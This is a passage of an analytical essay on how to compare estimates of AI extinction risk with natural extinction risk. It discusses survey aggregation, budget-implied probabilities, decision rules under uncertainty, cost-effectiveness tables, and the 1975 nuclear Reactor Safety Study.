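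That assumption drives Karnofsky's answer to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and threatens an unimaginably large harm if he doesn't get it. One could argue that even a 0.01% chance that the stranger is telling the truth makes it worth paying. Karnofsky takes a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of size X whose error is also X. The adjusted value is X / (X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so bigger threats deserve less attention. This is sensible for muggers, whose claims have no evidence behind them, but less obviously right for a danger that many specialists consider possible.

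### Average or middle value?

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, tried to allow for uncertainty about AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry for a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. He asked 42 people, mostly from online forums that often discuss AI risk, for the probability of each of the six steps in a chain like Carlsmith's. He told them to assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as a person in every area. A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times. He borrowed the method from a paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no aliens.

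Bates's best estimate was 1.6%. He also found that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, which the Future Fund had given as an example of a figure that would make it change course. He says the result is low because high and low answers don't cancel out when multiplied. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise it.

The same questionnaires can produce very different totals, however.

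| How the answers become one figure | Risk |
|---|---|
| Ask people for the overall risk directly | 23.2% |
| Combine everyone's answers at each step, then multiply the steps | 18.7% |
| Take the simple average of the 5,000 simulations | 9.65% |
| Take the middle value of the simulations | just under 3% |
| Take the geometric mean of the simulations | 1.6% |

A geometric mean is an average on a multiplicative scale, so it stays close to the middle value when the numbers span several orders of magnitude. Bates took the geometric mean of the odds and converted it back into a probability. He had also averaged odds to get the 18.7%, a method that gives answers close to 100% a lot of weight. Averaging the percentages at each step and multiplying the averages gives about 9.7%, almost the same as the simple average of the simulations, because the average of a product of independent quantities equals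 the product of their averages. The random mixing therefore did not lower the average risk, and the fall to 1.6% comes from the choice of summary.

Critics replied that 1.6% can't be the probability of the catastrophe if the simulations represent worlds we might be living in. About 5% of the simulations gave a risk of 50% or more, and those alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. Similarly, suppose a coin toss decides whether you use a machine that fails 1% of the time or one that fails 50% of the time. Over 1,000 uses, with a new toss each time, you should expect about 255 failures. If you used the geometric mean of the odds instead, you would expect about 91.

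Bates answered that his inputs were forecasts from different people, and that a geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to pool forecasts. Several critics accepted this for pooling but thought that anyone betting on the result should use the simple average. Bates cared less about the 1.6% than about the spread. He writes that an average can be a poor guide to action, just as a shop shouldn't order trousers for the average number of legs, which is slightly under two. A 1% risk from AI calls for different precautions than a 50% risk, so he wants funders to spend more on finding out how high the risk is.

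I think the critics are right about the single figure. Bates is right that the spread contains useful information, provided research could narrow it. But a handful of very low answers produced much of his result. When he discarded the most extreme answers, the geometric mean rose to around 7%. He also acknowledges that the method fails if the answers to different steps are linked, and taking each step's answer from a different respondent removes any link between them. Nate Silver's error about Trump came from ignoring such links.

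People need to summarize AI risk and natural risk in the same way, using either the average for both or the middle value for both. With the prior that treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, the survival record gave an average natural risk of about 1 in 16,000 a century and a middle value of about 1 in 190,000. Suppose we use the earlier marked-down figures for AI, an average of 1 in 300 and a middle value of 1 in 2,500. AI is then about 53 times as dangerous as nature if we compare averages, and about 75 times as dangerous if we compare middle values. Dividing AI's middle value by nature's average gives about 6, while dividing AI's average by nature's middle value gives more than 600.

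## Can decisions about these risks avoid subjective probabilities?

Nobody would need to average or discount risk estimates if people could decide what to do about AI and engineered germs without assigning a probability to either risk. Defenders of subjective estimates argue that this is impossible, because a government that refuses to state a probability must still set a budget, and they think the budget implies one.

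### Odds implied by a budget

Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a measure that cuts the risk of human extinction by a tenth. It values each of the world's 8 billion lives at $1 million, so extinction would cost $8 quadrillion. If the risk is p, the measure is worth 0.1 × p × $8 quadrillion, which equals its price when p is 1 in 800,000. A government that believes the measure would work and still declines to buy it is acting as if the risk were below about 1 in 800,000, even if its ministers say that nobody can assign the risk a probability.

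The American judge Richard Posner applied similar reasoning to real budgets in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). He divided the yearly spending on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, and treated the result as the yearly probability implied by the spending. Parson (2007) went through the calculations in *The Big One*, a review of the book. About $4 million a year was spent on the danger from asteroids. At $2 million a life, a two-kilometre asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people would cost $3 quadrillion, so the implied probability was about 1 in 800 million a year. The estimated probability was much higher, at 1 in 250,000, so Posner concluded that we should spend more. Parson agreed, because scientists know the odds of an impact fairly well.

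The method works less well when nobody knows the real odds. In a talk described in Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, Posner compared $2 billion a year of federal research with a $1 quadrillion loss from a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans. The implied probability was 1 in 500,000 a year. He said the true figure was much higher but didn't say by how much. The magazine objected that military operations, intelligence work and ordinary medical research also protect people from such an attack. It guessed that counting everything would put the implied odds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which corresponds to between $100 billion and $1 trillion of spending a year. The implied odds therefore depend heavily on which spending someone counts.

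Parson's deeper objection is that the right budget depends on how much good the money would do. If no available measure can reduce a risk, the best amount to spend is zero, however large the risk is. Or suppose spending 10% more would cut a risk by only about 1%. Even if a government spent exactly the right amount, Posner's division would then put its estimate of the risk at a tenth of its real estimate.

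The $1 billion example has the same weakness. The table shows what a refusal implies if the government's other beliefs change. The malaria figure is the $3,500 per life that Masrani's opponents used.

| What else the government believes | A refusal implies a risk below |
|---|---|
| The measure would certainly work | 1 in 800,000 |
| The measure has a 1 in 100 chance of working | 1 in 8,000 |
| The measure would work, but the same money could save people from malaria at $3,500 each | 1 in 2,800 |
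| The measure has a 1 in 100 chance of working, and the money could go to malaria instead | 1 in 28 |

One in 28 is about 3.6%, so a minister who accepted the AI experts' median of 3% could consistently reject the measure. Rejecting it commits her to some combination of beliefs about the risk, the measure and the other uses of the money, but not necessarily to a low estimate of the risk.

A reader commenting on the Normal Tech essay raised a further difficulty that applies to AI but not to asteroids. We can say how dangerous asteroids would be if nobody did anything about them. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what baseline risk a safety measure would cut by a tenth.

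Posner could be wary of these comparisons. In an online discussion, a man who lived near the White House suspected that a car was more likely to kill him than a terrorist was. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself again* (2005) quotes Posner asking how the man could know that, and accuses Posner of abandoning the method that made him famous.

### Numbers behind words

An official who won't state a probability will usually still call a disaster "unlikely". In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander points out that people are very unlikely to reach Pluto by 2050 and also very unlikely to reach the Andromeda galaxy, although reaching Andromeda would require overturning known physics. Space agencies would plan differently for a 5% chance of a Mars landing than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both.

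Such vagueness has had serious consequences. *War and Chance* (Friedman 2019) describes the report that the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave President Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. They wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who drafted the report later explained that "fair" was meant as a warning, and that the Chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. The head of the Marine Corps read the same phrase and thought the plan should work, and Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed it.

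Sherman Kent, an influential American intelligence analyst, called colleagues who preferred words to numbers "poets", according to Heard's (2019) review of *War and Chance*.

Numerical probabilities can also confuse people. In 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director said about 60%, and teams assigned to argue the sceptical side gave estimates as low as 30% or 40%. Obama later said the percentages had "disguised uncertainty". Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% estimate of an AI catastrophe as optimistic. They would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower.

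Friedman still thinks that stating probabilities as numbers helps. In experiments with more than 600 national security professionals, small differences in a probability changed participants' choices, even among those who insisted that such differences wouldn't matter to them. Explicit estimates also made participants more cautious about risking lives. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the results of a large geopolitical forecasting tournament to argue that numerical estimates are justifiable even in world politics. However, researchers could check the tournament's forecasts against what happened, which they can't do for forecasts of extinction.

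### What betting arguments prove

Some philosophers go further and argue that a rational person must have a probability for everything. Their best-known argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose someone is 10% confident that AI will cause human extinction and 95% confident that it won't. If she will pay what she considers a fair price for any bet, she will pay 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if extinction happens and 95 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. She has then spent $1.05 and can get back at most $1. Nobody could collect on the first ticket, but the argument is about her beliefs. To avoid a certain loss, her two figures must add up to 100%, and her other beliefs must also obey the rules of probability.

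A related argument concerns accuracy rather than money. On the Brier score, 7.5% and 92.5% would score better than her 10% and 95% whether or not extinction happens. She could therefore improve her accuracy by replacing her figures, without learning anything about AI.

Neither argument determines which probabilities she should hold. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance of happening and a 90% chance of not happening is coherent, and so is someone who gives it a one-in-a-billion chance and assigns the rest to its not happening. Masrani opens *The Credence Assumption* with a comment by Thornley, who argued that people must assign probabilities to avoid Dutch-book losses, and that all reasonable-seeming assignments favour work on the long-term future. The Dutch book argument supports only the first claim. The second depends on which assignments seem reasonable, and the two sides disagree about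 that.

Masrani rejects the first claim as well. He traces it to Cox's theorem, by which any measure of belief that meets three conditions must behave like a probability. One condition is that each belief has a single number attached. Masrani says that no law of nature requires this and that he chooses not to assume it. He quotes the researcher Kevin Van Horn, who notes that the condition makes any two claims comparable, so either one is more plausible or they are equally plausible. Ranking extinction from AI against extinction from an asteroid relies on that assumption.

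The Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* raises a more practical doubt. These coherence arguments concern ideal reasoners who already have a complete list of the ways the world could be. Someone who sits down at a poker table without knowing what a card game is should ask what the rules are before assigning probabilities to hands. Coherence doesn't settle whether researchers understand AI well enough to calculate its risks.

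Coherence has some practical use even for a government that never bets. Suppose one department pays $1 billion to cut the extinction risk by a hundredth, while another refuses to pay $1 billion to cut it by a tenth. If both measures would work, moving the money would reduce the risk ten times as much, and the government can see this without knowing how large the risk is.

### Choosing by criticism

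Masrani and Ben Chugg, his co-host on a philosophy podcast, think people can make good decisions without subjective probabilities. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani describes an alternative he takes from Popper and Deutsch. People think of as many options as they can, with a reason why each would work, then criticise them and ask others to do the same. They repeat both steps until one option survives, spending longer on decisions that matter more.

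Masrani tests the method on a story of Alexander's, in which NASA tells the president that a flying saucer will land within a day. Alexander argues that the president would alert the army but not the banana plantations because he thinks an attack is more probable than a request for bananas. Masrani denies that any probability is involved. In his account, the president considers alerting the plantations, sees that it would achieve nothing, and drops the idea.

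To know that it would achieve nothing, the president seems to need some view of what the aliens are likely to do. But Masrani is right that the president needs no figure, and that the method can produce options that a calculation would miss. When a friend couldn't decide whether to leave his job, Masrani asked whether he could go part-time. Masrani also says that he came to take the danger from AI seriously because other people's arguments defeated his first inclination to do nothing. So a person can reject every published probability of AI catastrophe and still want something done about the danger.

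Chugg argues in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* that if he believed safety work would cut existential risk by 5%, and someone else believed it would cut it by 10^(−19)%, there would be no way to decide between the two estimates. In the discussion below the post, a forum user, Linch, answered that we can check both people's track records on other questions. Linch also called it "epistemic anarchy" to refuse numbers as too imprecise and then rely on unstated intuitions to make decisions. Chugg replied that people who admit ignorance decide differently, because they stop looking for the best choice and instead prepare to correct their mistakes.

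That is good advice for most policies, but nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone. People have to criticize such a policy beforehand, with arguments about what would probably happen. Masrani's method also ends with one surviving option, whereas a treasury has to divide money among telescopes, vaccine research and AI safety, all of which may survive criticism. To divide it, officials need some idea of how much each would reduce the risk.

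### Justifying a number to the public

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of AI catastrophe, though not to companies or academics doing so. They largely agree with Alexander that people can assign probabilities to unique events. But unlike a tipster giving odds on a horse race, an official who restricts what people may do has to explain why, and can't if the forecaster had no explanation either. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal principle that a state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The principle matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly, as it would if a government stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify.

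They also worry that large stakes give these estimates too much influence. If billions of lives are at risk, even an estimated probability of 1% seems to justify halting AI development, which they think would be very unwise on so little evidence. A review quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) made a similar objection to Posner on democratic grounds, arguing that only political negotiation can resolve differences in how people see risks and that he was "addicted to the rule of experts".

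Molly Hickman, of the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that stated probabilities make people accountable. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Within days the forecasters' combined probability was 34%, while an article in *Foreign Policy* argued that Russia probably wouldn't invade. By 11 February 2022 it had risen to 70%, two days after Al Jazeera published a piece saying Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February.

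Hickman adds that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They call for policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and they predict that restricting AI would probably increase the danger. She asks by how much, and what range of estimates they have in mind. A reader of their essay similarly argued that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions would backfire.

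Stating probabilities as numbers can expose mistakes, as one of Hickman's examples shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, and gives that attack a 1% chance. But 1% of one in a thousand is 1 in 100,000, so the sceptic's overall estimate should be at least ten times the stated one. Nobody could have noticed this inconsistency if the sceptic had said only "very unlikely" and "more worrying".

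Forecasters are much harder to hold accountable in this way for estimates of extinction risk. The Ukraine question was resolved within eleven weeks, but forecasters of AI catastrophe can build a track record only on shorter-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on those questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about extinction.

The public-justification argument is strongest against an official whose only reason is a survey median. It is weaker against one who can point to something the public can examine, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and explain why it worries her. The argument also leaves out the people who have to bear a risk they never agreed to when a government lets companies build a dangerous system. They too can reasonably ask for a justification.

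### Methods that use no single probability

Decision theorists have methods for cases where nobody trusts a single probability estimate. The simplest, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to the $1 billion measure, this rule leads to the strange conclusion that the government should do nothing, because the worst outcome is extinction whether or not it buys the measure, and buying it also leaves the government $1 billion poorer.

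Under a second worst-case rule, a government minimises its greatest possible regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available would have been. The regret from refusing the measure is nearly $8 quadrillion if it would have saved everyone, and the regret from buying it is $1 billion if it was useless, so the government should buy it. But by the same reasoning it should also buy a defence against alien invasion, or anything else that could conceivably save the world. To avoid this, someone has to decide which scenarios are too far-fetched to include, and that is a judgement about probability.

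Robust decision making is a more careful approach, in which analysts work out how each policy would perform in many different scenarios, look for one that does acceptably in most of them, and then study the cases in which it fails in order to improve it. Narayanan and Kapoor's call for policies that suit a range of estimates is similar. The table compares the $1 billion measure with an invented alternative, a pause in AI development that costs $10 trillion and halves the risk. Each entry is the benefit minus the cost, with lives valued as before.

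| If the risk is really | $1 billion measure | $10 trillion pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | gains $80 trillion | gains $390 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | gains $800 billion | loses $6 trillion |
| 1 in a million | loses $0.2 billion | loses $10 trillion |

The cheap measure looks robust because it can never lose more than $1 billion, but in the first row a government that chose it would give up $310 trillion compared with a pause. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how seriously the analysts take a risk of 1 in 10, so they need a rough probability for that row, though not an exact one. A government can reduce this difficulty by planning, for instance by starting with the cheap measure and agreeing in advance which warning signs would trigger a pause.

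The third method uses a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Suppose officials will say only that the risk lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. The $1 billion measure is worth buying at any risk above 1 in 800,000, so they can approve it without narrowing the range. The pause is worth its cost only if the risk is above 1 in 400, which falls inside the range, so they need an additional rule to decide on it, such as using the middle of the range or keeping current policy. They also have to defend the ends of the range. If they lowered the bottom to 1 in 10 million, they would need an additional rule for the $1 billion measure too.

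People who hold a range of probabilities can protect themselves against Dutch books by buying bets only at or below the bottom of the range and selling only at or above the top. But they can miss a guaranteed gain. Someone whose range for an event is 10% to 80% may decline to pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it happens, and then decline to pay 40 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. Both tickets together would have cost 80 cents and were certain to pay $1.

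### Forced guesses

A government has to spend some amount on AI safety, even if that amount is zero, and its decision would be right for some levels of risk and wrong for others. We can work out the odds that its spending implies, as we could for an alien landing, but they don't show that the government knows anything about the level of risk. A goalkeeper facing a penalty also has to dive left, dive right or stay where he is, and we may learn nothing from his choice about where the ball will go.

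Friedman's case for numbers has the same limit, because a percentage doesn't add insight to a judgement that contains none. He argues that the worse people are at judging uncertainty, the more they should preserve whatever insight they do have. In the abstract of his chapter *Subjective Probability and International Politics*, he claims only that analysts can always express a judgement as a percentage if it contains any meaningful insight.

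He therefore wants analysts to report their confidence separately from the probability. In work with the economist Richard Zeckhauser, he divides confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far the analyst expects new information to change the judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on unreliable evidence and that reasonable opinion about them varies widely. A minister would learn more from a 1% risk reported with low confidence than from the 1% alone, but might still prefer an explanation. In the notes to their podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, Masrani and Chugg quote the forecaster Michael Story, who wrote that some of the most useful material in the British government during the Covid-19 pandemic was qualitative, explaining how the virus was likely to spread and what officials could do about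 it.

Alexander answers that a number can stand in for an explanation when the person giving it has one. He compares citing the 20% estimate of Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, with citing climatologists on global warming. Neither citation is an argument, but a listener can learn from either that someone who has studied the subject found the arguments convincing. Citing climatologists is informative because they largely agree. The tournament's AI experts did not, so the estimate a minister got from one of them would depend mostly on which expert she asked.

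## What choices does the comparison support?

A minister who can't decide which AI expert to believe can still use the survival record, because it limits how much of any extinction risk can be natural. Suppose she puts the chance that humanity dies out this century at 1%, the median superforecaster's estimate for the period to 2100 in the 2022 tournament. Our own species' record caps natural risk at about 0.115% a century (1 in 870), assuming that our chance of surviving this long was at least one in ten. She can then conclude, without estimating the risk from AI or engineered germs, that at least 0.885 percentage points of her 1% come from causes that aren't natural.

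The table gives the smallest share of the total that must come from other causes, for each combination of three totals and three ceilings. The 6% is the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100.

| Believed chance of extinction this century | Ceiling of 1 in 870 (our species, one-in-ten luck) | Ceiling of 1 in 140 (our species, one-in-a-million luck) | Ceiling of 1 in 8,700 (genus *Homo*, one-in-ten luck) |
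|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 89% | about 30% | 99% |
| 0.1% | none | none | 89% |

The argument is much weaker if she insists on near-certainty. The ceiling is then about 1 in 140, so as much as 0.7 percentage points of her 1% could be natural. But to believe the natural risk is that high, she would have to think our ancestors survived against odds of a million to one. The two averages from different priors, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 16,000, would make natural risk 5% or 0.6% of her total.

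The comparison shows that any large extinction risk must be mostly human-made, but not that a large risk exists. The minister's 1% estimate didn't come from fossils. Someone who puts the total risk at 1 in 2,000 is below both upper bounds on natural risk for our species, so all of it could be natural. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accordingly call their bound an "indirect and partial test" of the idea that human-made risks exceed natural ones.

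Besides AI and engineered germs, the "other causes" include nuclear war, climate change, technologies that nobody has invented yet, natural hazards that modern life has made worse, and combinations of hazards. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that if an engineered disease did cause extinction, it would most plausibly do so together with other disasters, and a list that gives each hazard its own row leaves out such combinations. So anyone who believes the total risk is large has good reason to look mainly at what people do, but no reason yet to put AI first.

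### How far the AI estimate could fall

To compare AI itself with nature, the minister does need an estimate, but a rough one is enough. She only has to check whether the estimates she takes seriously fall below the level at which AI and nature would be equally dangerous. The table shows this comparison for 0.25%, the lower quartile of estimates from the tournament's AI experts, which means three-quarters of them gave that figure or a higher one.

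| Natural risk per century | AI risk that would equal it | The experts' 0.25% divided by that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 140 (near-certain ceiling) | 0.7% | 0.35 |
| 1 in 870 (one-in-ten ceiling) | 0.115% | 2.2 |
| 1 in 2,000 (average, uniform prior) | 0.05% | 5 |
| 1 in 8,700 (genus ceiling) | 0.0115% | 22 |
| 1 in 10,000 (Ord's total) | 0.01% | 25 |
| 1 in 16,000 (average, other prior) | 0.006% | 40 |

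The middle half of the AI experts' estimates runs from 0.25% to 12%. The two ends differ by a factor of nearly 50, but the whole range lies above every natural figure except the near-certain upper bound. With that exception, AI risk ranks above natural risk anywhere in the range.

The middle half of the superforecasters' estimates of technological extinction risk runs from near zero to 1%. That range includes the 1 in 870 ceiling on natural risk, so their estimates don't show whether technological risk is above it.

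An AI estimate below the ceiling on natural risk may still be above the true natural risk, so it doesn't mean that natural risk is greater. The superforecasters' medians put AI risk well above natural risk, but someone who accepts their AI estimate and relies only on the survival record for natural risk can't confirm that ranking.

The minister also can't pick the right range by asking which group forecasts better, since short-run accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to beliefs about extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, more questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will be better evidence about which group foresaw the technology than about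 which group judged its dangers correctly.

Testing against a range of opinions also protects only against disagreement. If all the experts made the same mistake, their whole range would be wrong. Their median of 3% would have to be 26 times too high for the correct figure to be as low as the one-in-ten ceiling. That margin may not be enough, because the public's median fell 600,000-fold when the institute changed how it asked, though experts' answers are probably much steadier.

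Sometimes the test shows which missing number matters. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a 2026 model based on documented nuclear close calls, puts the yearly hazard for a civilisation with its weapons on high alert at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. That is far above the natural extinction rate, even allowing for wide uncertainty. But the model estimates how long civilisations survive, and a civilisation can end without everyone dying, so the comparison also needs the share of collapses that would kill everyone. To equal the natural ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year, that share would have to be 1 in 87 at the lower hazard, or 1 in 870 at the higher. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, so the ranking could go either way.

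### Matching the evidence to the cost

Whether AI poses a greater extinction risk than nature often makes no difference to what a government should do. In the earlier invented example, the $1 billion measure was worth buying at any AI risk above 1 in 800,000, and the $10 trillion pause in AI development at any above 1 in 400. AI risk passes the one-in-ten ceiling on natural risk at 1 in 870, but neither decision changes at that point. A superforecaster who put AI risk at 0.1% could be unsure whether AI was more dangerous than nature and still be sure that the $1 billion measure was well worth its price and that the pause was not worth buying.

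Research and monitoring are mostly cheap, and a government can stop funding them at any time. Monitoring has already lowered the estimated risk from asteroids. An asteroid at least a kilometre across hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, according to the frequencies that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected, which is a chance of about 1 in 5,000 in an average century. Now that astronomers have tracked 95% of these asteroids, Ord puts the chance for the coming century at 1 in 120,000. The estimate fell about 24-fold even though no asteroid was deflected. Close study of AI systems could instead raise the estimate of their risk, which would be just as useful to know.

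Restricting a technology that people already rely on costs far more, and whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on how well it would work. In the table, the cost stays at $10 trillion and only the effect changes.

| If the pause cuts the risk from AI by | It is worth its price when that risk is above |
|---|---|
| half | 0.25% |
| a tenth | 1.25% |
| a hundredth | 12.5% |
| nothing, or makes it worse | never |

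The superforecasters' median of 0.38% justifies the pause only if the pause halves the risk. The experts' 3% justifies it even if the pause removes only a tenth of the risk. If the pause removes a hundredth, even the experts' upper quartile of 12% isn't quite enough. No estimate of the risk could justify a pause to anyone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that restrictions would increase the danger. The disagreement over whether restrictions help is probably deeper than the one over percentages, and better forecasts of extinction wouldn't resolve it.

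Some restrictions require little sacrifice, though. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that they thought such bacteria would probably resist predators and get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants. No industry depends on mirror bacteria yet, and scientists can resume the research if the fears turn out to be wrong.

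Inaction can also be harder to undo. A company that lets anyone download an AI model can't recall the copies, whereas it can end a delay at any time, although people who would have used the model lose its benefits in the meantime. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes a worry that the stakes of extinction could be used to justify pre-emptive military attacks or authoritarian government. Such measures are about as harmful and as hard to reverse as any policy can be, and showing that AI is more dangerous than asteroids does almost nothing to support them.

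Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and are more willing to use forecasts when less is at stake, such as when preparing for economic disruption from AI.

Aryeh Englander, a Normal Tech reader, replied that if forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions would backfire either. He didn't conclude that governments should restrict AI. He was happy to accept policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but he thought they should also have to help if the risk is high.

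Englander is right that the original advice checks only the low end of the range. A government that did nothing would pass, because it would lose nothing if the risk were negligible. But his extra condition is also easy to meet, because almost anything that lowers the risk slightly will help when the risk is high. A policy can therefore pass at both ends and still do far too little when the risk is high. The $1 billion measure, for example, helps at a risk of 1 in 10 but falls $310 trillion short of the pause.

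Some preparations avoid the ranking problem because they work against several hazards. Dust from a large asteroid and smoke from burning cities would both block sunlight and ruin harvests, so food reserves would help after either. Scientists disagree about how bad the smoke would be. One team estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, while another expects much less soot. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that the likelihood and scale of such catastrophes justify prevention whether or not they could cause extinction, and that a civilisation that handles them well will be better placed to face an extinction threat. The argument is persuasive for nuclear war and disease, but less so for an AI system actively working against the survivors.

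### Why the largest risk may not come first

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that reducing natural risks may still be prudent, but that people with limited resources may do better to concentrate on the greater risks of our own making. The second claim also assumes that a dollar removes about the same fraction of either risk. An action's benefit per dollar is the size of the risk multiplied by the fraction the action removes, divided by its cost.

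Suppose a $100 million search for comets and asteroids would halve the risk from them, which Ord puts at 1 in a million this century, and a $10 billion AI safety programme would remove a thousandth of the risk from AI. These prices and effects are invented.

| Option | Risk removed per $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Comet and asteroid search | 5 in a million |
| AI programme, if the risk is 10% | 10 in a million |
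| AI programme, if the risk is 3% | 3 in a million |
| AI programme, if the risk is 0.38% | 0.4 in a million |

If the risk from AI is 3%, AI is 30,000 times as dangerous as comets and asteroids, but the search is still better value. The two options are equally good value at 5%, which is inside the middle half of the AI experts' estimates. AI is the larger danger throughout that range, but which option is better value depends on where in the range the risk lies. In this case the government could fund both, since the search would use only a hundredth of the larger budget, but it would have to choose if each programme cost $10 billion.

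The philosopher Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, explains that the value of trying to make a lasting difference to the world also depends on how much better the desired state is than the alternative, how far people can raise its probability, how long it would last, and how long the alternative would have lasted. Extinction is equally bad and equally permanent whether an asteroid or an AI causes it. The case for working on one risk rather than the other therefore depends on how much people can reduce each risk and how long the reduction lasts.

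Astronomers know what to look for when they search for asteroids, and an orbit they work out today will still be useful in decades. A safety technique for one generation of AI systems, however, may fail on the next. Tarsney also notes that people may fail to improve the distant future because they lack the power to do so, or because they have the power but cannot tell which actions would help. Governments could restrict AI, but people dispute whether restrictions would make things worse, so the difficulty for governments is mainly knowing what would help.

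The value of preventing one hazard also depends on the risk from the others. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 6 in every century, humanity would survive for another 550 years or so on average, so preventing one asteroid disaster would gain roughly that much time. At 1 in 870 per century, it would gain about 87,000 years. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future and believes that technology will stay very dangerous therefore has less reason to pay for telescopes to find asteroids. For the same reason, they should prefer AI work that lowers the risk permanently to work that lowers it only for the next few years.

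## How have governments ranked natural hazards beside threats they can only judge?

The asteroid search and the AI programme in the last example are imaginary, but governments have had to rank natural hazards beside dangers with little or no track record. The United States made one of the earliest attempts, which concerned nuclear power.

### Reactors and meteors

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how dangerous the country's power reactors were. No commercial reactor there had ever melted its fuel, but by the end of the study in 1975 they had run for only about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). By the method used earlier for human survival, which allows for one-in-ten luck, a record that long without a meltdown is compatible with a risk of up to 1 in 87 a year for each reactor. The commission expected about 100 plants by 1980,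 and at that rate they would have averaged more than one meltdown a year. The record was too short to show that the reactors were safe, so engineers had to calculate the risk.

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed a team of about 60 people. They built event trees, which start from a mishap such as a burst pipe and trace what could follow, and fault trees, which start from a failure and work back to its possible causes. They estimated how often each part would fail, using records of similar equipment where they had them and engineering judgement where they didn't, and combined these estimates to calculate the chance of an accident. Carlsmith's chain of steps towards an AI catastrophe works similarly, but the reactor team had far more steps and much better data for many of them.

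The executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) charted the risk from 100 reactors alongside the risks from earthquakes and meteors. Its main conclusion was that other kinds of accident and disaster were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. A table gave the average American's yearly chance of dying as 1 in 2 million from lightning, 1 in 2.5 million from hurricanes and 1 in 5 billion from a reactor accident.

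The notes under the charts gave uncertainty ranges. The true probability of a reactor accident might be five times higher or lower than the figure shown, while that of the largest natural disasters on record might be five times higher or twenty times lower. A reader of these notes would have concluded that engineers knew the frequency of an accident nobody had seen more exactly than the frequency of the worst recorded natural disasters.

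The charts also counted only deaths soon after an accident. The team explained that it had no comparable data on delayed deaths from other disasters. This made the comparison fair, but it left out cancers that develop years later, a large part of what people fear from radiation.

Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the commission appointed seven outside experts to review it. Some had criticised the study, some had defended it, and others had not been involved. Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the group. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the calculated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low. But they were certain that the study's team had understated the uncertainty by putting it at a factor of five, though they couldn't say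 what the right factor was.

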